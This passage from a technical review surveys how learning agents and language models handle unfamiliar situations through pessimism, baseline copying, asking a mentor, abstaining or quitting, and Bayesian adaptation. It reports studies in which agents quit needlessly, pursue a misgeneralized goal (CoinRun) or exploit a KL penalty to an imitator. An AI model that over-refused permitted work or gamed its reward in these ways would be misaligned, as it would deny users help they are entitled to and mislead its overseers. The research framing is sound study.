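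To see how much data this takes, the team added a little random noise to the rewards and trained on part of the dataset. With 10% of the digits, smaller values of k still led to more requests for help, and the effect was stronger than with the full dataset. With 1%, or 600 images, the effect disappeared. The networks had too few examples to learn that asking for help gives a steady reward, so they probably disagreed about that reward on new images too, and asking for help looked no safer than guessing.

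Testing on familiar digits alone would not have revealed that the agent lacked caution. The 1-of-20 policy trained on 600 images still named about 96% of familiar test digits correctly when it planned for all of them together.

The situation is worse if the safe option never appears in the data. In Kang's reward predictor, the constant for an action is the total reward from taking it divided by the number of times somebody took it. If nobody took it, that is zero divided by zero, so the network's output for the action is arbitrary. A pessimistic method such as Jin and colleagues' would apply its largest penalty to the action. So a delivery robot whose log contains no calls to an operator has no more reason to call one than to drive into the alley.

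Good data from familiar places can also mislead. In both studies, the designers guaranteed that the safe option would keep its value on new images, but this isn't guaranteed in the real world. If a robot's log showed thousands of harmless stops on pavements, the networks in an ensemble might all agree that stopping on a railway crossing is harmless, simply because they had learned from the same pavement data.

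### Language models and blind guesses

A chatbot faces a similar one-step choice between guessing and admitting that it doesn't know when it gets a question it can't answer. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns how to answer unfamiliar questions from the fine-tuning examples about things it hadn't already learned. The model can't work out the right answers to those examples, so it learns the best blind guess for them as a group. It later gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

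They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

In a similar test on trivia, the team replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The resulting model gave that answer more often the less familiar a question was. When the team put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity. For these models, the safe option has to be the answer to unfamiliar questions in the data, not just a common answer overall.

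The payoffs matter here as they did with images. In a reinforcement learning test, a correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. With four choices, a blind guess is worth

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

One model received a penalty of 3 for abstaining, and another received no penalty. On unfamiliar questions, the first increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained, as one would expect from the difference in penalties.

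In one case from the same paper, pessimistic estimates do prove useful for guiding a model's behavior. The team trained models to write biographies and plot summaries, using a second model to score their factual accuracy. To make this reward model give low scores to claims it couldn't judge, they trained it on text from the same underlying language model, whose writing on unfamiliar subjects was mostly wrong and so mostly received low scores. With this cautious reward model, 64% of the claims in the biographies were true, compared with 53% for a standard reward model. For plot summaries, the figures were 80% and 54%.

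Low scores helped because the writer could omit a doubtful claim. In the team's scoring, a true fact earned 2 points, a false one lost 3, and an omitted one scored 0. Pessimism lowered the estimated score for including the claim but not the score for omitting it. In the robot's unfamiliar state u, by contrast, a flat penalty lowers the estimates for all the options equally.

### Giving an agent permission to quit

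Language models can also act as agents that send emails, move money or change files, where mistakes have consequences and there are many chances to make them. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the option to quit a task in 144 scenarios where the user's request was harmless but left out something important. Another language model simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

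Each model worked under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting, and another said only that the agent could quit if it wanted to. The most detailed set required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. That set also told the agent to continue if some action was definitely safe or if the agent could safely find out more first.

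| Model | Safety, no mention of quitting | Safety, option to quit | Safety, detailed instructions | Quit rate, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across the 12 models, the bare option raised safety by 0.17 on average, and the detailed instructions raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the detailed instructions, although GPT-4o's fell by about 0.31. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to send their entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent notices the ambiguity but sends the money to the first address anyway when it has only the bare option, whereas it stops and asks when it has the detailed instructions.

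Offering these models a safe option therefore has little effect, much as it did for the single network in the digit task. Llama 3.3 70B never quit under the bare option, yet its safety score rose by about 0.10, so changes that small can occur without any quitting. The scoring also favours quitting, because an agent that stops before any risky step gets the full 3 points for safety. Every scenario was risky by design, so only the helpfulness score could show needless quitting.

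*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out and the other contains a single reason not to. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always quits scores zero. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Skill at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining.

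### From one choice to many

Some agents in that benchmark stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one, they cancelled before finding that there was no suitable seat, so the user had no flight by the time they reported the problem. Asking about a boot always gives a reward of 0.25, but when an agent acts over many steps, the value of stopping depends on what it has already done.

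Kang and colleagues leave open how the optimal constant solution affects Q-learning and other multi-step methods, and a simple example suggests why it could go wrong. Suppose drivers in a robot's log brake mostly in front of hazards, where the average return is −3, and keep driving mostly along clear pavement, where it is 8. A Q-network that fell back on averages like these would keep driving in an unfamiliar street. It would rate braking lower because drivers braked in worse situations, even if braking had improved the outcome every time.

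One way around this is to try every option from the same starting point. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this with language-model agents at 1,036 points in simulated tasks. From each point, they made the agent take each permitted kind of step once: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. After each of these steps, the agent finished the task on its own. They used the 3,115 outcomes to train a separate controller that chooses the kind of step.

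In that data, 4.3% of the runs that began with a question to the user included a serious error, meaning an irreversible action without the required permission, compared with 3.7% of the runs that began with an irreversible step. The comparison isn't exact, because an irreversible step was permitted at only about a fifth of the points. Still, one cautious step didn't make the rest of the task cautious. The data also covers only single interventions, not repeated ones, so the team's controller hands back control once it has proposed the same kind of step three times in a row.

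Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried their method on a longer task, in which a car drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch space, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. At top speed, it can travel one space further than it can see. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the test.

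Policies that planned for average rewards almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious k-of-N policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and were going more slowly when they did hit one. The training data never showed a collision on the road, but some of the networks predicted that the penalty seen in the ditch would also apply there, and the cautious policies gave those predictions more weight. If no network had predicted a penalty on the road, planning for the worst predictions would not have slowed the car.

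*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) later extended the method to a plant-watering robot that sees its rewards in only one half of a room. With a single reward model, the robot watered cacti in the other half about as often as ordinary plants, although watering a cactus gives a reward of −1. The researchers then put cacti in both halves, added new kinds of plant to the half without visible rewards, and trained 500 reward models. With a single model, the robot watered one of the new kinds about four times per run. A 1-of-10 policy watered it about a fifth as often and still watered ordinary plants freely.

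Most of the evidence in that experiment comes from this one kind of plant. The single-model robot gave the other new kinds almost no water, so there was little watering to reduce. Its average for the remaining kind was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8. Leaving a plant alone carries no penalty in this task, so the robot always had a safe alternative.

In the driving experiment, the agent was uncertain only about the rewards. It knew exactly how the car moves and could calculate the result of each policy for every possible state. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this a strong assumption that most practical uses would have to relax. Without it, they expect a reliable method would have to consider policies that depend on everything the agent has seen so far, which quickly becomes too much to compute.

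For the car in snow, the uncertainty is largely about how the car will move. On the simulated road, braking always reduces the speed by one unit. On ice, braking might do almost nothing, and the agent could not learn this from 2,000 models of the reward.

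## Copying a baseline or asking a mentor: theorems and tests

An agent that can't learn from its own data how to drive on ice may still act sensibly by copying a baseline policy, such as an older controller, or by asking a mentor. A mentor is a person or trusted policy that chooses an action when the agent asks. Either way, the agent needs a trigger, a condition under which it stops following its own value estimates. Researchers have proved guarantees for triggers based on too little data, on too low a value, and on too great a distance from any situation the mentor has already handled.

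### Copying where the data is thin

Suppose an older controller drove the delivery robot while it recorded its log, and drove tolerably well. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe a method called SPIBB that learns a better policy from the log but returns to the old controller wherever the evidence is weak. SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If the count for action a in state s is below a threshold N, the new policy π copies the probability that the baseline π_b gives to that action:

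π(a|s) = π_b(a|s)

The rest of the probability goes to whichever well-counted action has the highest estimated value. The table below adds invented counts to the paper's four-action example, with a threshold of 10.

| Action | Times in the data | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
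| 4 | 8 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Argmax would always pick action 4, which has the highest estimate but has been tried only eight times. SPIBB leaves actions 1 and 4 at their baseline probabilities and gives action 3 the combined baseline probability of actions 2 and 3. The looser variant may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it, so it drops action 1.

In a state with no data, every count is zero, so the new policy copies all of the baseline's probabilities. The looser variant does the same, because no action's probability may exceed its baseline value and the probabilities must add up to 100%. The value estimates have no effect here, even if they are tied, too low or meaningless. In the unfamiliar state u, the new controller therefore brakes or swerves as the old one would.

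Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return falls short of the baseline's by at most

(4V / (1 − γ)) · √[ (2/N) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) ]

less whatever improvement the data appears to promise. V is the largest possible return, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The proof assumes a finite number of states, exact knowledge of the baseline, and data that the baseline itself collected.

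One of the paper's tests uses a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest possible return of 1. With δ at 5% and a threshold of 20, which the team tried, the expression comes to about 128, far more than the largest possible return. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. The theorem describes how the possible loss shrinks as the threshold rises, but at practical thresholds the evidence for SPIBB comes from experiments.

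The test results are encouraging. The team generated data and trained policies on the grid 100,000 times, then measured average performance across all runs and across the worst 1%. Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data held only one or two examples of them. The looser variant of SPIBB beat the baseline even when averaged over its worst 1% of runs, although the safety theorem doesn't cover that variant.

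Two pessimistic methods in the same test had a different problem. One planned for the worst model that the data allowed, and its agent learned to ignore the goal and stay in the middle of the grid, where data was densest. The other subtracted an uncertainty penalty for rare actions. Its average was very good with the penalty setting at 0.003, but at 0.004 and above its agent also stayed in the middle, and at 0.002 and below it behaved like ordinary training. With SPIBB, an agent that runs out of data keeps doing what the baseline did, which here meant heading for the goal.

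When states never repeat, an exact count is zero almost everywhere, so the agent would keep copying the baseline. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues used a pseudo-count instead. Each logged example of the same action adds 1 − d to the count, where d is its distance from the current state, and adds nothing if d is more than 1. Two examples of braking at distances of 0.3 and 0.6 give a count of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the trigger for copying the baseline now depends on distance. With a count threshold of 1 or more, SPIBB beat the baseline on average, and with 8 or more it also did so in the worst 10% of runs. Standard deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline. The team chose a task where plain distance between states is a sensible measure of similarity, which it would not be for camera images.

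### A budget instead of a threshold

A sharp threshold treats nine tries and zero tries alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead give each state a budget ε for departing from the baseline:

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the actions, and e(s, a) is a bound on the model's error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. Suppose for simplicity that e is 1 divided by that square root. In the table above, moving 10 percentage points from action 1 to action 4 then uses 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.35, or about 0.085, of the budget. A budget of 0.1 allows the move, while SPIBB forbids it. As a count falls to zero, e grows without limit, so no budget allows any change in a state with no data, and the agent again copies the whole baseline there.

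In the team's tests, the soft version beat the original on both average performance and safety. Its more general theorem also assumes that, if the agent follows the baseline, the expected error at the next step is at most κ times the current error, with κ below 1/γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the expected error can grow by at most about 5% a step. The assumption fails wherever a well-covered state can lead to one that never appears in the data, as when a gust of wind takes the robot from s to u, because the paper's formula then gives a finite error followed by an infinite one. Another theorem in the paper avoids this assumption but requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state. Nadjahi and colleagues call this a strong constraint that leads to conservative solutions.

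### When the baseline is only a record

The new agent can run an old controller in any state to see what it would do, but human drivers leave only a record of what they did. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline from that record. If drivers visited a state 40 times and braked on 30 of those visits, the estimated probability of braking is 75%. If no driver visited a state, every action there is given the same probability.

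The robot has no instruction to copy in u, the one state where it has nothing else to go on. It would therefore choose at random and do no better than a pessimistic agent that breaks ties at random.

Simão and colleagues nonetheless prove a safety guarantee, which is the same as for a known baseline plus an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded trips. This is possible because the guarantee concerns the average return from the task's normal starting state. If hundreds of trips never reached u, the baseline rarely goes there, and bad behaviour in u hardly changes the average. The guarantee does not cover a robot that a passer-by has just set down in u.

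For a task with continuous states, the team trained models to imitate the recorded behaviour instead of counting. Such a network will output probabilities in u, but they won't be based on anything drivers did there. If it falls back on its optimal constant solution, it will choose each action about as often as drivers chose it over the whole log, so a delivery robot will mostly drive on.

A mathematical argument suggests that even a perfect imitator has this problem. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrator's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the record, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then acts differently. Both programs fit all the data so far, so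 the imitator has to give the different action some probability, even if the demonstrator would never take it.

If an agent only imitates a person, a small probability of doing something the person would never do may cause little harm. It becomes a problem when designers train an agent to maximise reward and use a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep it close to the imitator, because staying close to a good imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose a trusted driver never swerves, while the imitator and the agent both swerve 0.5% of the time. The divergence of the agent from the imitator is zero and that of the driver from the imitator is about 0.005, but the divergence of the agent from the driver is infinite.

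The main theorem shows that an agent can adopt the new behaviour permanently for a total penalty of about 20 bits if the extra code for the switch is 20 bits long, because the imitator then assigns the switch a probability of roughly one in a million. This bound doesn't depend on how much data the imitator learned from. More data does leave fewer simple events that are unprecedented, but their number falls so slowly that the safe limit on the penalty hardly rises. In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent against the language model Mixtral 8x7B and found that the agent exploited simple behaviours to which the model did not assign a very low probability. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

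SPIBB is less exposed to this because it fixes the probability of a low-count action instead of penalizing changes to it. If the estimated baseline takes such an action 0.5% of the time, the agent can't take it more often, but it will still take it 0.5% of the time even if the real driver never would. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory, this avoids the problem they describe, but they had no practical version to test.

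### Asking when the worst case is worth nothing

Earlier work by two of the same researchers builds asking into pessimism itself. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the agent holds a collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates its belief in them by Bayes' rule. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its belief, say 95%, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value among them. It also learns models of the mentor from the occasions when the mentor has acted. Values lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent decides whether to ask as follows:

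1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. It calculates X, the value that this mentor would achieve in this world.
3. It calculates Y, its own best worst-case value.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for instance from anywhere between 0 and 2.
5. It hands the choice to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Comparing with X lets the agent distinguish known danger from ignorance, which a cut-off on its own score can't do. In the well-understood dangerous state k, the mentor could do no better than the agent under any of the models. If X and Y are both 0.1, the agent never asks, because Z is always positive. In u, the mentor might well achieve 0.6 in the sampled world, while the agent's worst case is 0.05. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks about 28% of the time.

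The zero rule resolves the tie that left the robot in u without an instruction. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the robot rolling onto a railway track. If the collection of models is rich enough, it includes one that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen contradicts this model, so its probability remains a fixed fraction of the true model's. With β high enough, it stays among the models the agent plans for, and any action that would bring about E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent takes another action if one has a worst-case value above 0, and otherwise the mentor chooses.

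The agent therefore asks the mentor when its value estimates are uniformly low. This works only if an estimate of zero always reflects ignorance. Cohen and Hutter assume that every real reward exceeds some small positive number, so no state is truly worth zero. Pessimistic value iteration doesn't make that assumption, so its zeros can reflect either ignorance or a state that is truly worth zero.

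The rule also helps when the passer-by sets the robot down on the track. The robot has never taken any action on a track, so the worst case for every action is 0 and the mentor takes over. Once the mentor has driven the robot off the track and the rewards have continued, that single demonstration is enough to refute the model that predicted zero reward forever.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will probably never be the one to cause E for the first time. The chance that it does is at most

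(1 − β) / w

where w is the initial belief in the model that predicts disaster after E. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one part in a hundred million of 1. Nobody has to describe E in advance or recognise it as a catastrophe. Two further results concern performance. In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent may also outdo its mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads pays twice as much, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

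The setup is highly idealised. The true world and the mentor's true policy must both be among the agent's models, and the mentor must be present at every step and reply before anything else happens. Calculating the agent's beliefs is intractable for any large set of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, so they set no cap on how many questions the agent asks first.

The safety theorem also doesn't guarantee that E won't happen, because it allows the mentor to cause E. If the mentor were the remote operator who steered one of Coco's robots into a glass bus shelter, the crash would not contradict the theorem.

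### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Measuring distance to earlier situations is much simpler than weighing every possible world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff at each step as the chance of getting through it without irreparable harm. The product of these payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The goal is for both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the run gets longer.

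In general this is impossible. The proof divides the range of possible inputs into many sections and uses a separate coin toss to set which of two actions is safe in each, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections and has to guess in them. In one version of the construction, each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 chance of disaster, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Its chance of surviving is around 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

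To escape this result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn from examples. They measure simplicity by the VC or Littlestone dimension, which are standard gauges of how many arbitrary patterns a family can fit. (With the VC dimension, the inputs must also not be too concentrated.) Their other assumption, which they call local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor chose some action in state s′, then using it in state s lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

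L · (distance between s and s′)

compared with what the mentor would do in s, for some constant L. A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrates this with X-rays. A spot of 3.1 mm probably carries much the same cancer risk as one of 3 mm. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two are not really similar, and the measure of distance ought to reflect that.

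The agent in the 2025 paper works like this:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, which has been predicting the mentor's choices, proposes an action.
2. The agent searches the unfamiliar states it has asked about before for those where the mentor chose that action.
3. If the nearest is more than ε away, it asks, does what the mentor says and adds the state to its list.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps getting examples.

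The trigger for asking depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose the mentor once chose to brake on a street very similar to the current one, but has only ever chosen to swerve on quite different streets. The robot can then brake without asking, but has to ask before it swerves.

The guarantee comes from multiplying two limits. The learning algorithm makes at most R wrong predictions, and local generalization keeps the harm from each one below L · ε. In the version that adds up the harm from each step, the total is therefore at most L · ε · R. If L = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and R = 5, this limit is 0.1. A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful, but the agent has to ask the mentor more questions because it needs a precedent in more separate regions of the state space.

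When n numbers describe each state, the paper's best balance between harm and questions makes both the harm and the share of steps with a question shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over a run of T steps. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent asks about 3% of the time if n is 1, 10% if n is 2, and 68% for the simulated half-cheetah, whose state has 17 numbers. Getting the half-cheetah's share down to 1% would take about 10⁷² steps. These are worst-case bounds, and real states may vary in far fewer ways than their raw numbers suggest. Still, the guarantee that an agent will become self-sufficient has little practical value for a robot whose state has many numbers, unless someone finds a much more compact description of that state.

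### Mistakes that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the comparison covers each situation separately. But a robot's choices also determine which situations it meets later, and some choices can't be undone. The follow-up illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which from what it already knows.

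Many guarantees avoid this by judging the agent only from its current state. A robot that has driven into a canal then counts as doing well, since no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues place Cohen and Hutter's performance result in this group, and use a stricter comparison themselves, in which the mentor starts where the agent started and follows its own path. Driving into the canal then counts against the agent.

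They prove that some algorithm meets this standard with no resets and infinitely many possible states. Its average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor both approach zero. The proof relies on the fact that the agent never sees its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so one guarantee against catastrophe covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. They can then choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving from one state to another. An agent that does well on all of these can't stray far from the states the mentor would have reached, so it earns a similar reward.

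These bounds are all relative to the mentor. A mentor who is 99.9% safe at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, yet an agent that matches this mentor exactly has zero regret. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation and say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, it may be better not to build the system.

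### The same situations under each trigger

| Situation | Low count (SPIBB) | Low value (Cohen and Hutter) | Distance (Plaut and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger that the agent knows well | Follows its own estimates | Rarely asks, since the mentor could do little better | Follows its own choice if the mentor made the same one nearby |
| The unfamiliar state u | Copies the baseline | Asks for certain if every worst case is 0 | Asks |
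| A glass shelter that looks like open pavement | Follows its own estimates | Asks only if a plausible model predicts a crash | Follows its own choice |

All of these triggers can distinguish a known danger from an unfamiliar state. The glass shelter is harder because an agent that relies on counts or distances will find many precedents for driving ahead if glass and empty air look alike to its sensors. Local generalization is false under that measure of similarity, so the theorem does not apply.

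The designs also differ in timing. A robot can look up a baseline's action in a fraction of a second, but a human operator may be slow or busy, and the mentor theorems assume that nothing changes in the world until the answer arrives. In practice, the robot could call the operator and follow a baseline while it waits, but none of these theorems covers that combination. The baseline would also need to be designed for waiting, since an old controller that keeps driving could take the robot further into trouble.

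### Whether trained agents ask in time

The theorems specify when an agent should ask a mentor. Trained networks don't come with counts or lists of precedents, so experimenters usually look for signs of uncertainty in the network instead.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tried this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training, but could be anywhere in the test. The agent had learned to run right rather than to get the coin, and would often jump straight over it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as mentor and supplied an action whenever the first agent asked.

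The team first had the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take, using five measures of uncertainty. With each measure, the agent got more coins than it did when it never asked, even if it asked rarely. But it hardly ever asked when it came to the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and by then it had already made the mistake.

Next they used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which scores how unusual an input is compared with the training data. It barely improved on the earlier measures when applied to the raw picture, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels, but it did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the picture. The team also tested asking at random moments. For the same number of questions, random asking clearly beat the five uncertainty measures and roughly equalled the detector. Trinh and colleagues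 suspect that random questions helped because many came early, before the agent had gone wrong.

To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask, an advantage a real agent couldn't have. Both did far better than random asking. The controller given the raw picture asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller given only the first agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1% of steps) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

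This suggests that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin altogether. Running right was enough to succeed in training, so tracking the coin would not have improved the agent's performance. If the coin is missing from the representation, no uncertainty measure based on it can detect that the coin is misplaced. A delivery robot trained on streets without level crossings could have the same problem, because its representation might not distinguish rails from other marks on the ground.

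CoinRun is one game, and the agent there learned by trial and error, not from a fixed dataset. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, by Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), extends the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, other video games and a simulated robot arm. At each step, the agent either acts or hands control to an expert, and it can take control back later. It doesn't interact with the expert during training. The score includes a fixed penalty for using the expert's help, and the team averaged results over a range of penalties, up to one large enough that handing over the whole task would score about zero.

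It is hard to choose how readily an agent should ask for help when the unfamiliar tasks aren't available in advance. The team tuned this setting on a weaker agent, which they trained on only a few of the familiar tasks so that it would struggle with the rest. The fully trained agent acted as the expert, and the team kept whichever setting worked best. Methods tuned this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments. The approach requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and the team left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak agent.

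Of 23 methods for deciding when to ask, even the most successful had the best score in only three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with the frequency tuned in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of the agent's confidence did significantly better in 10 environments than Deep SVDD, which detects unusual observations. This is some evidence against the idea that an agent should ask whenever its surroundings look unusual. The agent may not need help in unusual surroundings, for example when only the colour of the walls has changed.

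As in CoinRun, there was plenty of room for improvement. Controllers trained with access to the real expert and the test tasks did substantially better in 10 environments, and in 15 they did better when given the raw observation, either alongside the agent's internal signals or in place of them. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the usual rules, under which the agent asks for help whenever a single score crosses a threshold, are too simple.

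The experts in both studies were programs that knew the test tasks and replied within the same step. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that people are less consistent and that the burden of asking them varies with circumstances. If a robot calls a driver from a quiet corner, the driver can take a minute to look around, but if it calls from a level crossing, there may be no time to answer.

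## Adapting on the spot: the Bayesian case against fixed caution

A robot that gets no answer from its operator can still learn from what happens on the street. If it brakes and slides, the road is slippery, and it could use that fact a second later. Most offline methods don't allow this, because their policies depend only on the current state. If the robot returns to its starting state after a failed attempt, it will make the same attempt again.

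Some researchers argue that an agent in an unfamiliar state should act on what it observes there, instead of following a rule fixed during training. They consider following a fixed rule a more basic fault than too little or too much caution.

### When a failed try is worth making

Suppose the robot reaches a gate of a kind it has never met. The gate opens if the robot pushes the correct side, and left and right are equally likely. Getting through is worth 1, and turning back is worth 0.3. A push on the wrong side costs 0.2, after which the robot can push the other side. Trying is then worth

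0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

and the robot should push. The second push accounts for 0.35 of this value, because a robot that turned back after one failure would average only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.55. A robot that kept pushing the same side could lose 0.2 again and again.

An agent that scores each push by its worst immediate result gives both sides −0.2 and turns back. But the worst result of the whole plan, pushing one side and then the other if necessary, is 0.8. So even a completely pessimistic agent should push, if it can make plans that rely on remembering the first result.

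Now suppose that a wrong push tips the robot into a canal, which ends the trip and costs 10. Trying is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5

and turning back is clearly better. If a wrong push is final with probability p and otherwise costs 0.2 as before, trying is worth 0.9 − 5.4p. That beats turning back only when p is below about 11%.

### Many environments behind one dataset

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, give the general argument. A fixed dataset shows how the world behaves only where it has coverage. Many possible environments fit the data equally well there and differ elsewhere. Given some initial beliefs, Bayes' rule assigns each environment M a probability P(M | data), and a sensible agent maximises its average return over them:

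J(π) = Σ P(M | data) · (return of policy π in M)

The agent is in one of these environments but can't see which. This makes its task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Even a robot with perfect sensors faces one, because the hidden part is how the world works. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) introduced this idea for agents that train in a limited number of settings, and called the problem an epistemic POMDP because it results from missing knowledge.

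When an agent can't observe everything relevant about its environment, it can learn from what it has already tried. Two robots may stand at the same gate with identical camera images, but if one has just pushed the left side and the gate didn't open, it should push the right. The 2022 paper proves that the best policy needs only the current state and the agent's updated belief about which environment it is in.

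The paper also shows how much worse a policy can do without memory. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states, n steps from either end. The exit is at one end, but the data doesn't show which, and each step gives a reward of −1. An agent with memory can walk to one end and, if the exit isn't there, walk back to the other. This takes either n or 3n steps, for an average of 2n. A memoryless policy can't do this because it would have to move in opposite directions from the same state on the way out and on the way back. The agent can then only wander, which takes at least n²/2 steps on average. When n is 100, the average is 200 steps with memory and at least 5,000 without it.

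Ghosh and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, APE-V, which trains several value networks and gives each a weight. The policy maximises the weighted average of their values. After each real step, the agent compares every network's estimate with the reward it received plus that network's discounted estimate for the next state, and multiplies the network's weight by

exp(−(difference)²)

before rescaling the weights to add up to one. If two networks start level and one is wrong by 2 while the other is exactly right, the weights move from 50% each to about 2% and 98%.

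They tested this in a simulated room with four doors, one of them unlocked. A photograph of a plane, car, ship or truck showed which one. An agent that misread the photograph walked to a locked door. A fixed policy then kept walking into that door until time ran out, while APE-V changed doors and often got out, even when only one of its five networks had read the photograph correctly.

The pessimistic agent in this test scored each action by the networks' average estimate minus a penalty for their disagreement. It did worse than a single network and often got stuck before trying any door. In one case, one network favoured going right and another favoured going up, so both actions received large penalties. The networks agreed about an action that left the agent where it stood, so that action scored best even though it could never succeed.

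The gains were smaller on mazes shown as images. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for the pessimistic version. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%. The improvement was slight on standard walking and running tasks, which Ghosh's team attributes to data that leaves few distinct possibilities open.

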